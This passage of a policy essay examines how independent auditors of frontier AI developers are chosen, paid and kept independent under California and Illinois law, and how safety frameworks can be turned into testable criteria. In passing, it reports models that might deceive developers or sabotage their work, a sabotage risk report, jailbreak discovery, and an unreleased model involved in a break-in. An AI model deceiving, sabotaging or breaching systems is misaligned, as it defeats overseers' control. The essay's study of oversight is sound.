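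SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, adds a voluntary tier above registration. According to Mondaq, applicants for designation as an independent verification organization (IVO) must show the agency that they have expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing metrics and methods for doing so. A designated IVO must report every year on its methods, changes in its governance, and any funding sources that bear on its independence. The Illinois act does not require an auditor to be an IVO, but designation would still be the best available proof of "demonstrated competence", since a state agency would have examined the auditor's expertise.

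A developer gains some legal protection by submitting to an audit under SB 813. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome, though Mondaq says the exact meaning is unclear. Under the 2025 draft, certification by a designated private body would have created a presumption that the developer was not liable, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which summarises related bills. Dropping that presumption was good for auditors' independence, because developers will push harder for a clean report if it is worth more in court.

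### The executive order and the November report

Governor Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that brought some of these dates forward. The agency must publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and set up the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Mondaq lists the same dates but in another passage gives 1 May for the registry too. The ban on unregistered audits still begins in 2029. If the agency meets the May deadline, developers will have the criteria eight months before the Illinois duty starts.

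The order also brought in four experts to advise the state on changing its law. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists them as Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, three of whom have worked for or advised the federal government. The agency consulted all four experts and the state's emergency services office on its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which came out in mid-November.

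The report would turn California's voluntary tier into something close to a licensed profession. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state would set baseline standards, and licensed IVOs would turn them into testing procedures, assess the large developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or expertise. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report also says the state should consider assigning auditors itself and should add a surcharge to audit fees to help pay for CalCompute, a public computing service. The surcharge is an odd idea if there are already too few auditors. Developers would have to pay it once audits were compulsory, but they would then have a reason to buy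 the cheapest audit the law allowed.

None of this is binding. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and any they pass next year will go to Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra.

### How auditors lose their independence

The fee is the most obvious source of pressure on an auditor. Illinois forbids a developer to make payment conditional on the result, but a developer that dislikes one year's report can hire someone else the next, and auditors know this. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington think tank, compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. An AI developer could do something similar, without bribing anyone, by asking several firms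 how they would interpret "material" before choosing one.

Other work for the same client is harder to police because much of it is useful. Goodfire's analysis of OpenAI's training runs is meant to help with debugging and alignment, and ITPro reports that OpenAI's own researchers are its "primary audience". If Goodfire later audited a promise about the same training runs, it would be judging work it had helped with. One of the ideas behind Newsom's order has the same flaw. *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that the proposals under consideration included having independent third parties write the developers' safety plans. An organisation that wrote a company's plan could not credibly audit the company against it.

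People also move between developers and auditors, and probably have to because the field is small. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Someone who has run a developer's evaluations knows what shortcuts developers can take, so barring all former employees would make audits worse. The risk to independence is greatest when the move is recent or still to come. An engineer who managed a developer's tests for weapons-related capabilities until March should not be auditing them in June, and an auditor who hopes for a better-paid job at the developer has a reason to avoid criticizing it.

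AB 1405 handles the first of these cases but only half of the second. An auditor may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the developer in the preceding 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. People on the team may not discuss jobs with the developer during the audit, but they can start talks the day after it ends. The 2025 version barred an auditor from accepting employment with the developer for a year afterwards, a rule the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysts described as a way to prevent collusion, but the enacted version leaves it out. A waiting period might have discouraged good people from doing audit work, a serious drawback when there are so few of them, but six months would have been a fair compromise.

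The threat to independence most particular to AI is that auditors depend on developers for access. An evaluator needs the developer to supply unreleased models, logs, computing credits and engineers' time, and most of this still comes by invitation. Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them. Donors provide most of METR's funding, so the pressure evidently doesn't depend on fees. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, says that evaluators tell her much the same thing. She asked them what they were leaving out in order to be let back in.

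In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Under the November agreements, Apollo Research may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. An unapproved employee with something awkward to disclose would therefore have to do so with the company's knowledge. Critics regard this as a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that they can use an established process to get company statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, says the access is deep and covers the tools and models that matter most for checking safety claims.

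Both accounts can be true. Some control over conversations is reasonable when a stray remark could reveal a trade secret, and the assessors agreed to the terms. But they will hear little from employees who fear for their jobs, and those employees often know which promises the company has broken. An auditor under the Illinois act should refuse to let the company control its conversations with employees, or disclose the condition in the report as a limit on the work.

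More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September proposing instead that developers give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety employees, and full editorial control. If a developer expelled one group for a critical report, the others would still have access and could publicize the expulsion.

| Threat | Illinois act | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial interest | Banned in both directions | Banned if it could reasonably be expected to impair independence |
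| Fee that depends on the result | Banned | Only the general independence rule applies |
| Auditing one's own earlier work | No specific rule | Banned |
| Team members who recently worked for the developer | The report must disclose conflicts | Excluded for 12 months if they had material responsibility for the subject |
| Team members who want to work for the developer | The report must disclose conflicts | No job talks during the audit, no waiting period after it |
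| Developer's control of access | Right to materials reasonably necessary for the work | The report must describe gaps in access |

Licensed accountants follow their profession's code instead of the independence rules in the right-hand column. The Illinois rule depends heavily on the meaning of "financial interest", which the act does not define. Shares clearly count, but it is less clear whether a reselling agreement or a large consulting contract does, and a court may eventually have to decide. Until then, a developer would be safer treating both as disqualifying.

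### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Factories in western India provide the best evidence on whether such pressures corrupt auditors and whether changing who pays them helps. In the state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute must have an outside auditor measure their emissions. The plants used to choose and pay their own auditors, much as AI developers will in Illinois.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants, run with the state's pollution regulator. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old arrangement. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then returned to a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more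 if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), while the researchers' own measurements put the figure at 59 percent. The false readings clustered just below the legal limit, as they would if auditors were choosing numbers to satisfy the regulator. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Their plants also cut emissions by about 28 percent compared with plants under the old arrangement. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator receiving accurate reports.

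The researchers introduced all the measures at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the central payment might get much less than an 80 percent improvement. Auditors would no longer fear losing the client, but they could still save a day's work by inventing the readings.

Several features of the experiment have no equivalent in frontier AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors, so an auditor who angered one plant lost little, and random assignment seldom brought the two together again. If a state had five developers and three qualified auditors and assigned them at random each year, each auditor would face a given developer about once every three years on average, which is often enough for a grudge or a friendship to matter. Five companies are also too few for anyone to measure the effect of a reform with any confidence.

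Repeat checks of the kind used in emissions audits would work only in part for AI audits. An engineer can measure the same chimney again, and the second reading shows fairly well whether the first was reported honestly. A second AI auditor can likewise check from the logs whether a test took place before release and on the right version, or rerun the test if the developer has kept the model. But two honest auditors may well disagree about whether a deviation was material, so a reviewer could not fairly conclude from their disagreement that either was dishonest.

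The Gujarat plants cut their emissions because they expected truthful reports to have consequences, and the regulator could shut them down. The Illinois fines are too small to worry a large developer, so accurate reports there might have to influence developers mainly through embarrassment, lawsuits and pressure from customers.

The finding about auditors' motives should carry over best to AI. Gujarat's auditors had professional qualifications and a legal duty to report accurately, yet most reported the numbers their clients wanted. AI evaluators may be more committed to their cause than pollution auditors were, and some would rather go out of business than sign a false report. But the law can't rely on that commitment once audits become a routine business for firms that entered it for the money.

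### Who should choose and pay

Letting the developer choose and pay its auditor has practical advantages. The company knows which specialists its framework calls for, can vet them before showing them its most sensitive systems, and can have them at work within weeks. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but an American listed company must disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreement with the old one, and the lead audit partner must rotate off after five years. The Illinois act has neither rule, so a developer could drop a difficult auditor without telling anyone.

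Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to contribute to a common fund that pays the evaluators, so that developers do not directly pay the auditors who assess them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) sets out her organisation's proposal for a body that would run such a fund and accredit the evaluators. Anthropic's June policy framework, which the Assembly committee quotes, also supports government or pooled funding so that evaluators can stay "financially independent of any given developer". Anthropic's support is useful, though it has little to lose if it expects to do well in audits.

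The weak point of a pooled fund is its governance. The fund would have only a few large contributors, and one dissatisfied developer could cripple it by leaving if contributions were voluntary, so they would have to be compulsory. If developers held most of the board seats, auditors would face pressure from the industry instead of from one company. The fund would not solve the access problem either, because the developer would still control the models and its engineers' time.

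Having the state assign auditors would deal with shopping for auditors most directly. The arrangement that researchers tested in Gujarat included both random assignment and payment from a central fund. State assignment also needs the most from government. Officials would have to know enough to match a team to a framework, and to exclude anyone with a conflict from a list that might have only three names. A governor who was courting an AI company, or fighting one, could also pressure officials over who got the job, so a random draw among qualified teams would be safer than an official's choice.

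One objection to mandates applies to all three models. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, and that assessors then struggle to win the cooperation needed for deeper changes. The group's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Bauer-Kahan worries more that voluntary testing will be a performance for the public, and thinks that strong legal requirements prevent this. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that a legal requirement achieves little by itself when the client controls the auditor's income, and a good deal more when it doesn't, which is an argument for changing how auditors are paid before adding more audits.

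In a market this small, the best arrangement would probably be to license a few audit teams, assign one at random from those without a conflict of interest, and pay it from a compulsory fund. The same team would stay for two or three years so that it has time to learn the company's systems. Licensing alone would still let the developer decide who gets next year's contract. The Illinois act would have to be amended before the state could assign auditors, because it requires the developer to retain the auditor. A pooled fund may be possible without an amendment, because the act provides only that a developer "may" compensate the auditor and does not forbid others from doing so.

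Developers that must hire an auditor for 2028 can adopt some of these protections by contract. A board committee, rather than the executives who run the safety programme, could select the auditor for a fixed three-year term that the company cannot end early because of a finding. The company could also publish the fee, list any other business it has with the auditor, and promise to explain any change of auditor. The contract should set out the auditor's access to staff as well as documents, since the act guarantees access only to documents.

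## Turning a safety framework into statements that can be tested

An auditor must first work out what the developer promised. Companies write safety frameworks for their staff, legislators and the press, so the frameworks mix firm promises with explanations, hopes and forecasts. For each promise, the auditor then needs to know what evidence would show that the company had broken it, because a promise cannot be tested if no evidence could show this.

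### What makes criteria suitable

Accountants already have rules for this. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board publishes a standard called ISAE 3000 for attestations on anything other than historical accounts. Under it, an auditor may accept a job only if the criteria have five qualities:

- Relevant criteria lead to a conclusion that helps readers decide something. A promise to test models for weapons knowledge is relevant to the public, but a promise to use a particular brand of testing software isn't.
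- Complete criteria leave out nothing that could change a reader's decision. A framework that ignored models used only inside the company would be incomplete for anyone worried about another break-in like the one at Hugging Face.
- Reliable criteria lead different auditors with the same evidence to much the same conclusion.
- Neutral criteria do not favour a particular result. A developer that moved its danger threshold to just above its newest model's score would fail here.
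- Understandable criteria let readers see what the conclusion means.

The American standards have a shorter list: relevance, objectivity, measurability and completeness. Both sets of standards require the criteria to be available to readers, and ISAE 3000 expressly rules out vague descriptions of expectations as criteria.

Auditors normally presume that criteria set by law are suitable. This presumption helps little with safety frameworks, because Illinois legislators made the frameworks binding but left each company to write its own.

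An auditor who finds the criteria unsuitable before accepting the job must ask the client to change them. If the client does not, the auditor must decline, unless the law requires them to do the work, in which case they may not claim in their report to have followed the standard. An auditor who discovers the problem after accepting must discuss it with the client, then either withdraw, where the law allows, or issue a report that gives a conclusion with reservations or no conclusion.

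The Illinois act requires developers to hire an auditor, but auditors are free to decline. If every qualified firm turned down a developer because its framework was too vague, the developer would violate the act and have a strong reason to rewrite the framework. More probably, a firm will take the job and exclude the promises it can't test. This is honest if the firm lists the exclusions next to its conclusion, but too many exclusions would make the criteria incomplete.

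### Eight passages from three frameworks

Most of the passages below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. The OpenAI wording is from the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework. The Google DeepMind wording is from a 2025 edition of its framework. Homewood and colleagues cite that wording as an example of a commitment that is hard to measure.

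| Wording | Developer | Testable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Anthropic | As written | The publication dates settle it |
| Unredacted Risk Reports go to "a large number of Anthropic employees (at least 200)" | Anthropic | As written | The figure makes "large" harmless |
| An analysis "within 30 days of determining" that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Anthropic | After interpretation | The company decides when the 30 days start |
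| "Track and report noteworthy changes and deviations" from the protections in a Risk Report | Anthropic | After interpretation | Somebody must define "noteworthy" |
| Models at the High level need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" | OpenAI | After interpretation | Somebody must set the level that counts as sufficient |
| "Put significant effort into investigating" the case for risk | Anthropic | No | Almost any effort could qualify |
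| "We may also use this feedback to improve or refine the report itself" | Anthropic | No | Nobody can break a permission |
| "Expect concrete measures implemented to reach each level of security to evolve substantially" | Google DeepMind | No | It is a forecast |

Words of degree, such as "sufficiently", "significant" and "appropriate", are hard to test because the auditor has to decide what level they require. An auditor who decided whether OpenAI's safeguards were sufficient would be making an adequacy assessment. OpenAI's leaders make that decision on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group, so an auditor can instead check whether the group reviewed the safeguards before the release and what standard it used. The audit report should make clear that this tests whether the right people made the judgement but doesn't establish that the judgement was correct. "As appropriate" is even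 harder to test. Anthropic promises evaluations by its own staff "and by external parties as appropriate", so it could use no external parties and still keep its promise.

The word "may" in a safety framework gives the company an option. Homewood and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 policy, which allowed the company to consult outside experts before making its final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. They suggest naming the conditions that would require it to do so. Some optional clauses still include a testable commitment. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones, but said it would publicly acknowledge the change. An auditor could check for that acknowledgement.

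A company that writes "we expect to" is making a prediction, and a wrong prediction isn't a broken promise. Anthropic broadly expects "to lead the industry in practices that reduce the risks from AI", and nobody could audit that. The Illinois ban on misleading statements may give auditors a limited way to check whether such predictions were honest. Internal emails, for example, might show that nobody at the company believed a forecast when it was published.

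Even a numerical deadline may need interpreting. Anthropic (2026) records in its public log of policy changes that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month interval ended, and that its definition of the interval had been ambiguous. Its current promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months is also ambiguous, though less so. A report may describe the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so an auditor should settle at the start whether the six months run from that date or from publication.

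The most precise-looking threshold in the policy may be the hardest to audit. It concerns AI systems that speed up AI research, and Anthropic would treat it as crossed in either of two situations:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI progress is running, or is about to run, at twice the normal rate, and automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause.

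Anthropic gives an example of the doubling. If computing power normally triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the effective scale of training grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At twice that rate of progress, two years of growth would happen in one, and the scale would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times. But the auditor would also have to know how fast progress would have been without AI's help, and no log contains that figure. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

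Crossing the threshold makes outside review compulsory for any heavily redacted Risk Report. Anthropic announced in November that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The article, an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report, does not identify the part.

In February 2026, Anthropic avoided relying on an untestable threshold by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. It judged that the model had not crossed an earlier version of the AI-research threshold, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had committed to publishing such a report for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. An auditor can check whether a report exists much more easily than whether a company was right that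 its model hadn't crossed a threshold.

### Rewriting a vague promise as a control

A vague promise becomes testable when someone turns it into a control with an owner, a trigger, a record and a pass condition. For example, the "noteworthy changes" promise in the table commits Anthropic to keep its practices in line with the protections it has described in a Risk Report, or else to track and report noteworthy departures from them, generally in a later report. The details below are invented, but the method would work for most promises of this kind.

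1. Find out what would break the promise. Anthropic may change its protections, so a change alone is not a breach. The breach is a noteworthy change that it does not report.
2. List what the promise covers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on monitoring the internal use of its models, isolating models during training and tests, reviewing code changes and securing model weights. Each protection described there goes on the list.
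3. Replace "noteworthy" with facts. Suppose a change counts if it switches off a listed protection, or narrows it to fewer models or users, for more than 24 hours. The figure is arbitrary, but people who think 24 hours is too long now have something to argue with.
4. Name an owner. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees the policy, and that officer could keep the register. The heads of the teams that run the protections would have to report changes to the officer.
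5. Set the record. Within three working days, the team head enters the date, the protection affected, the reason and the name of whoever approved the change.
6. Write the pass condition. The control passes if every qualifying change in the system logs also appears in the register and in the next Risk Report.

The next step is to look for loopholes in the draft. A team could switch off monitoring for 20 hours a day without reaching the limit on a single interruption, so the control should also cover interruptions that total more than 24 hours in a month. A well-run company should also be able to pass. Engineers who pause monitoring for an hour each week to update the system would stay within the monthly limit.

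The rewrite doesn't capture Anthropic's statement that it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. The register would help someone judge whether the attempt was strong enough, but no pass condition will settle that.

Management should write the controls, or at least formally adopt them, so that auditors do not review their own work. The developer should also publish its interpretation of the framework, redacted where necessary, because readers can't understand a conclusion if the definition of "noteworthy" is private.

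### Using the text, controls or maturity levels

Homewood and colleagues compare three ways of applying a whole framework. The one that needs the fewest resources is to grade the text as written. The reviewer marks each commitment as a pass or a fail, or uses a scale with "partially compliant" in the middle. Outsiders can follow the results because each grade corresponds to a sentence they can look up. The weakness is that the grade doesn't show how the reviewer interpreted the commitment. A company that promises to seek internal and external feedback on a report might pass by sending one email or by holding a month of meetings.

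In a control framework, the company turns each commitment into an objective and lists the controls that support it, as in the rewritten promise above. The reviewer tests a random sample of controls for each objective. In Homewood and colleagues' mock example, the objective is that a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) stays accurate after release. Its controls include two designated monitors, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. Companies already use this method for financial reporting and information security, so staff and auditors know how it works. But it costs more, and rigid controls can make it harder for a company to respond to new risks.

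A process-maturity framework grades how well established a process is, usually on five levels. Homewood and colleagues apply one to a company's promise to forecast when its models will reach dangerous capabilities. At level one the company does little or no forecasting, and at level three it forecasts consistently and uses the results in its decisions. At level five its forecasts match those of the best human forecasters, and a reviewer can recalculate the scores. Companies often aim for level three. The method suits work that people can do well or badly, and a company can use it to see what to improve next. But organisations seldom use it to check compliance, and someone at the company has to choose the target level.

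For an audit under the Illinois act, the control framework is the best of the three. Homewood and colleagues also use it in both of the more demanding packages they recommend, while their minimal package uses the bare text and none uses maturity levels. The auditor has to say whether the developer has "substantially complied", and a maturity rating of "level three" does not establish that. Controls can also mislead, because in the mock example the monitors could be in post and every meeting could take place while the safety case went out of date unnoticed. The auditor should therefore treat the controls as evidence and still judge whether the developer met its published commitment.

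### Two readings of one sentence

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and as a precaution treated it as its first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, soon alleged that the release broke OpenAI's safety framework and therefore California's SB 53. The group read the framework as requiring models at that level to have safeguards against misalignment, which protect the company if a model deceives its developers or sabotages their work. It said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI maintained that it had followed the framework.

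OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. In the model's system card, it said the safeguards were necessary only when a High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged that the model lacked this ability and said it was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

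The two sides agreed on most of the facts, so more evidence would not have settled the matter, and an auditor would have had to choose a reading of the published text. The best starting point is what an informed outsider would have understood the text to mean before the release, because outsiders had nothing else to rely on. An earlier internal memo recording the narrower reading would be evidence of OpenAI's good faith. A reading that first appears in the release documents deserves much less weight, because the company would be choosing the criterion when it already knew the result.

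OpenAI's reading makes some sense as a safety policy, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer opportunities for sabotage. But it would have left the auditor with another problem, because OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and expert opinion. The Midas Project argued that the company could not show that the model lacked the ability.

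Under the Illinois act, an auditor could report such a release as a deviation and include the company's explanation, since the report must cover the rationale for each deviation. That would be right if the published text did not mention autonomy as a condition. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping a dated record of how it interprets its framework. Anthropic gives its Responsible Scaling Officer the job of "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and an auditor should ask for the records of those calls and check that each one came before the decision it affected.

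### What the law asks developers to write

SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, was meant to prevent such disputes. It would have required a developer to state the requirements of its safety protocol "in an objective manner" and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. The developer would also have had to implement the protocol "as written" and describe in detail its testing procedure and the conditions under which it would shut a model down. The required audit would have covered all of these duties, so the auditor could have reported vague wording as a violation in itself.

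The Illinois General Assembly asks for a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten topics, and California used the same wording in SB 53. A developer could truthfully write that it approaches a topic case by case, and almost anything it did would then comply.

Two provisions in Illinois help a little. Developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, to make claims about models easier to verify. When the auditor finds material deviations, the report must include any recommendations for improving the developer's policies and processes, where the auditor can recommend clearer wording.

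There are good reasons for the looser formula. Anthropic says that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will be enough. A legislature that demanded those details now would get legally binding guesses. A rule requiring only that promises be easy to check can also backfire, because the easiest promises to check are often trivial. SB 1047 avoided that by combining the rule with a duty to take reasonable care. Developers already know their procedures, such as who decides, by when and on what record, so Illinois legislators could have kept a narrower version of the rule that covered only those.

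### Anthropic's rewrite of its own criteria

Anthropic's policy shows how much the criteria can change when the audited company controls them. It has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026, so an auditor reviewing that year would have to match each decision to the version in force at the time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped that commitment.

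Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. If it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in developing highly capable models, or if all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* puts the change more bluntly, reporting that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

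The old promise was not easy to audit either, since "acceptable levels" is as vague as "sufficiently". The testable part was the list of specific controls for each AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for its tiers of protection. Anthropic now calls such lists "overly rigid" for future models and asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. An auditor can check that the argument exists and that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved it, but judging its strength requires an adequacy assessment.

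Anthropic added testable procedures in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and in later revisions. It must publish regular Risk Reports, disclose every redaction in them, and give its board quarterly updates on reports of noncompliance. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and notes that Anthropic can change it at any time. His criticism is fair about the level of safety but less fair about the procedures, which an auditor could test more easily than most of the earlier policy.

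A commitment can also become more precise but less strict. Until July, Anthropic promised unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular security clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, which is just as easy to check but weaker in a growing company.

The 2024 rewrite shows more directly how a company can loosen its own targets after missing them. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed four shortfalls, all of which it considered to pose minimal risk. One was the three-day delay, and the new policy extended the testing interval from three months to six. Another was that some tests were not designed to provide a safety margin the policy called for, and the new policy replaced the margin with a more general requirement. Anthropic said that the short interval had led to rushed tests and that nobody knew how to calculate the margin with confidence. Still, an auditor who came a year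 later would have found the company in compliance with the loosened rules.

Anthropic sometimes writes statements that can be tested. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal, set in February 2026, to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks (ways to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The goal had a deadline of 1 January 2027 and called for a report comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic reported on 19 October that it had met the goal on 6 October. The company judged the result itself, but an auditor could repeat the comparison. However, Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as "not hard commitments", so it doesn't consider this one binding, even though it is among the company's most checkable statements.

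An auditor also has to ask which document is the framework. The Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate compliance documents, partly because the policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, which are far larger than the 50 casualties in the statutes. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin accuses Anthropic of being the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" beside its main policy, with no binding provisions on the internal use of models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin's wider criticisms by listing costly decisions the company had made, including delaying a model and supporting SB 53. Those decisions are evidence of good faith, but an auditor can test only the company's written commitments.

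If Anthropic designates only the compliance document in Illinois, the mandatory audit will mostly not cover the better-known policy. That policy would then be subject mainly to the ban on misleading statements and the outside review that Anthropic has promised roughly once a year, which covers only its "main procedural commitments".

### Whether audits reward vague promises

A developer practically can't break a promise of "timely" testing, unlike a promise to test each model within 30 days. Under the Illinois act, a developer that breaks a promise could face a fine and a signed public finding from 2028, but the act has no penalty for vagueness. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviewing very vague commitments could become a box-ticking exercise.

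There is no direct evidence yet that audits make companies write vaguer promises, because no mandatory audit has taken place. Anthropic said it dropped its commitment to pause because of competition. Its history does suggest that a company will loosen a promise when it becomes harder to keep, and audits will make breaking a promise more damaging.

The best counterargument is that specific promises can be bad ones. Holden Karnofsky, who promoted if-then commitments in 2024, advocated Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake, according to Mowshowitz's earlier post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The three-day delay partly supports him. Anthropic says the extra days produced better tests, and rushing tests to please an auditor would make nobody safer. But an auditor would almost certainly have treated three days as immaterial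 and accepted the explanation, so Anthropic did not need three more months to solve that problem.

Publicity also restrains companies. A developer in Illinois will have to publish a justification for any material change, and Anthropic's rewrite brought it a lot of bad press. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and made future trust harder, though he credits the company with saying so in advance. Publicity probably protects well-known promises better than obscure ones. Few journalists will notice when a company changes "will" to "aims to", so the auditor should compare each version of the framework with the last and list the promises that became weaker.

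The rules on suitable criteria should in theory discourage vague promises, since an auditor can't give a clean opinion on a promise that nobody could break. But the developer chooses the auditor, and some firms will be more tolerant than others. Homewood and colleagues suggest requiring reviewers to point out commitments that need more definition. Auditors could also publish a count of the promises they tested as written, tested after interpretation and could not test. They could include it in the description of their method that the Illinois act already requires. Two developers might both have "substantially complied", but the count would show that the auditor could test 30 of one company's 40 promises and only 10 of the other's. A company could inflate its score by adding trivial promises, so the auditor should name the untestable ones as well as count them.

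## Setting the scope and the level of assurance

Before testing starts, the auditor and the developer must agree how much of the company the audit covers, how sure the auditor must be before signing, and how serious a failure must be to count against the developer. They normally record these choices in a contract called an engagement letter. A narrow scope and a high threshold for counting failures can lead to a clean report even if the developer hides nothing.

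### Which models and teams the audit covers

The Illinois act gives the developer and auditor little choice about which commitments to audit. The auditor reports on compliance with the whole of Section 10, so they can't drop the framework's cybersecurity chapter even if it is awkward. They can only decide how much work each requirement gets. A promise to test a model for weapons knowledge deserves days of work, but the list of languages the model supports, which developers must also publish, needs only a few minutes.

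Choosing which models to audit is harder. The framework must cover the developer's "frontier models", and any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) counts toward the 10²⁶ operations that define them. A large developer has many such models, including previews for business partners, versions adapted for one customer, and models that only its own staff use. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "portfolio blindness" for examining the best-known product and treating it as typical of the company. Under the Illinois act, a developer deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party for use, so a version built for one bank is in scope, just like a public chatbot. Internal models are also in scope because the framework must cover the risks of internal use. An audit limited to released products would have left out the unreleased model that took part in the Hugging Face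 break-in.

A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, using far less computing power than the act's threshold. The small model may pick up many of the same abilities, but the act doesn't cover it. An auditor can tell readers whether the developer's framework covers such models voluntarily.

The auditor should start from the developer's records of how it used its computing power, because asking only for a list of models lets the developer decide the scope. Suppose the developer lists nine frontier models, but the records show eleven training runs above the threshold. The other two may be failed experiments or models that a research team uses every day. The auditor should find out which before agreeing on the scope.

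According to the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025), the auditor of a sustainability report determines the "components" of the work, which can be subsidiaries, departments or activities. This rule is also useful for auditing a frontier developer, where the sensible components are the groups that could break one of its promises. They include the researchers who train models, the security team, the salespeople who can get safeguards loosened for an important customer, and perhaps a sister company that runs the data centre. The research network's security matters as much as the public product's, because a thief who copies the model weights gets the model without the product's safeguards.

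The auditor also has to ask what the developer left out. The IAASB's guide gives the example of a mining company that reports on its progress towards the UN's development goals but omits the one on life in the oceans. An auditor who didn't know that mining can contaminate water might not ask why. Likewise, a framework with long chapters on biological weapons and one paragraph on internal use may reflect the company's real risks or just which subject was more comfortable to write about.

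### How sure the auditor must be

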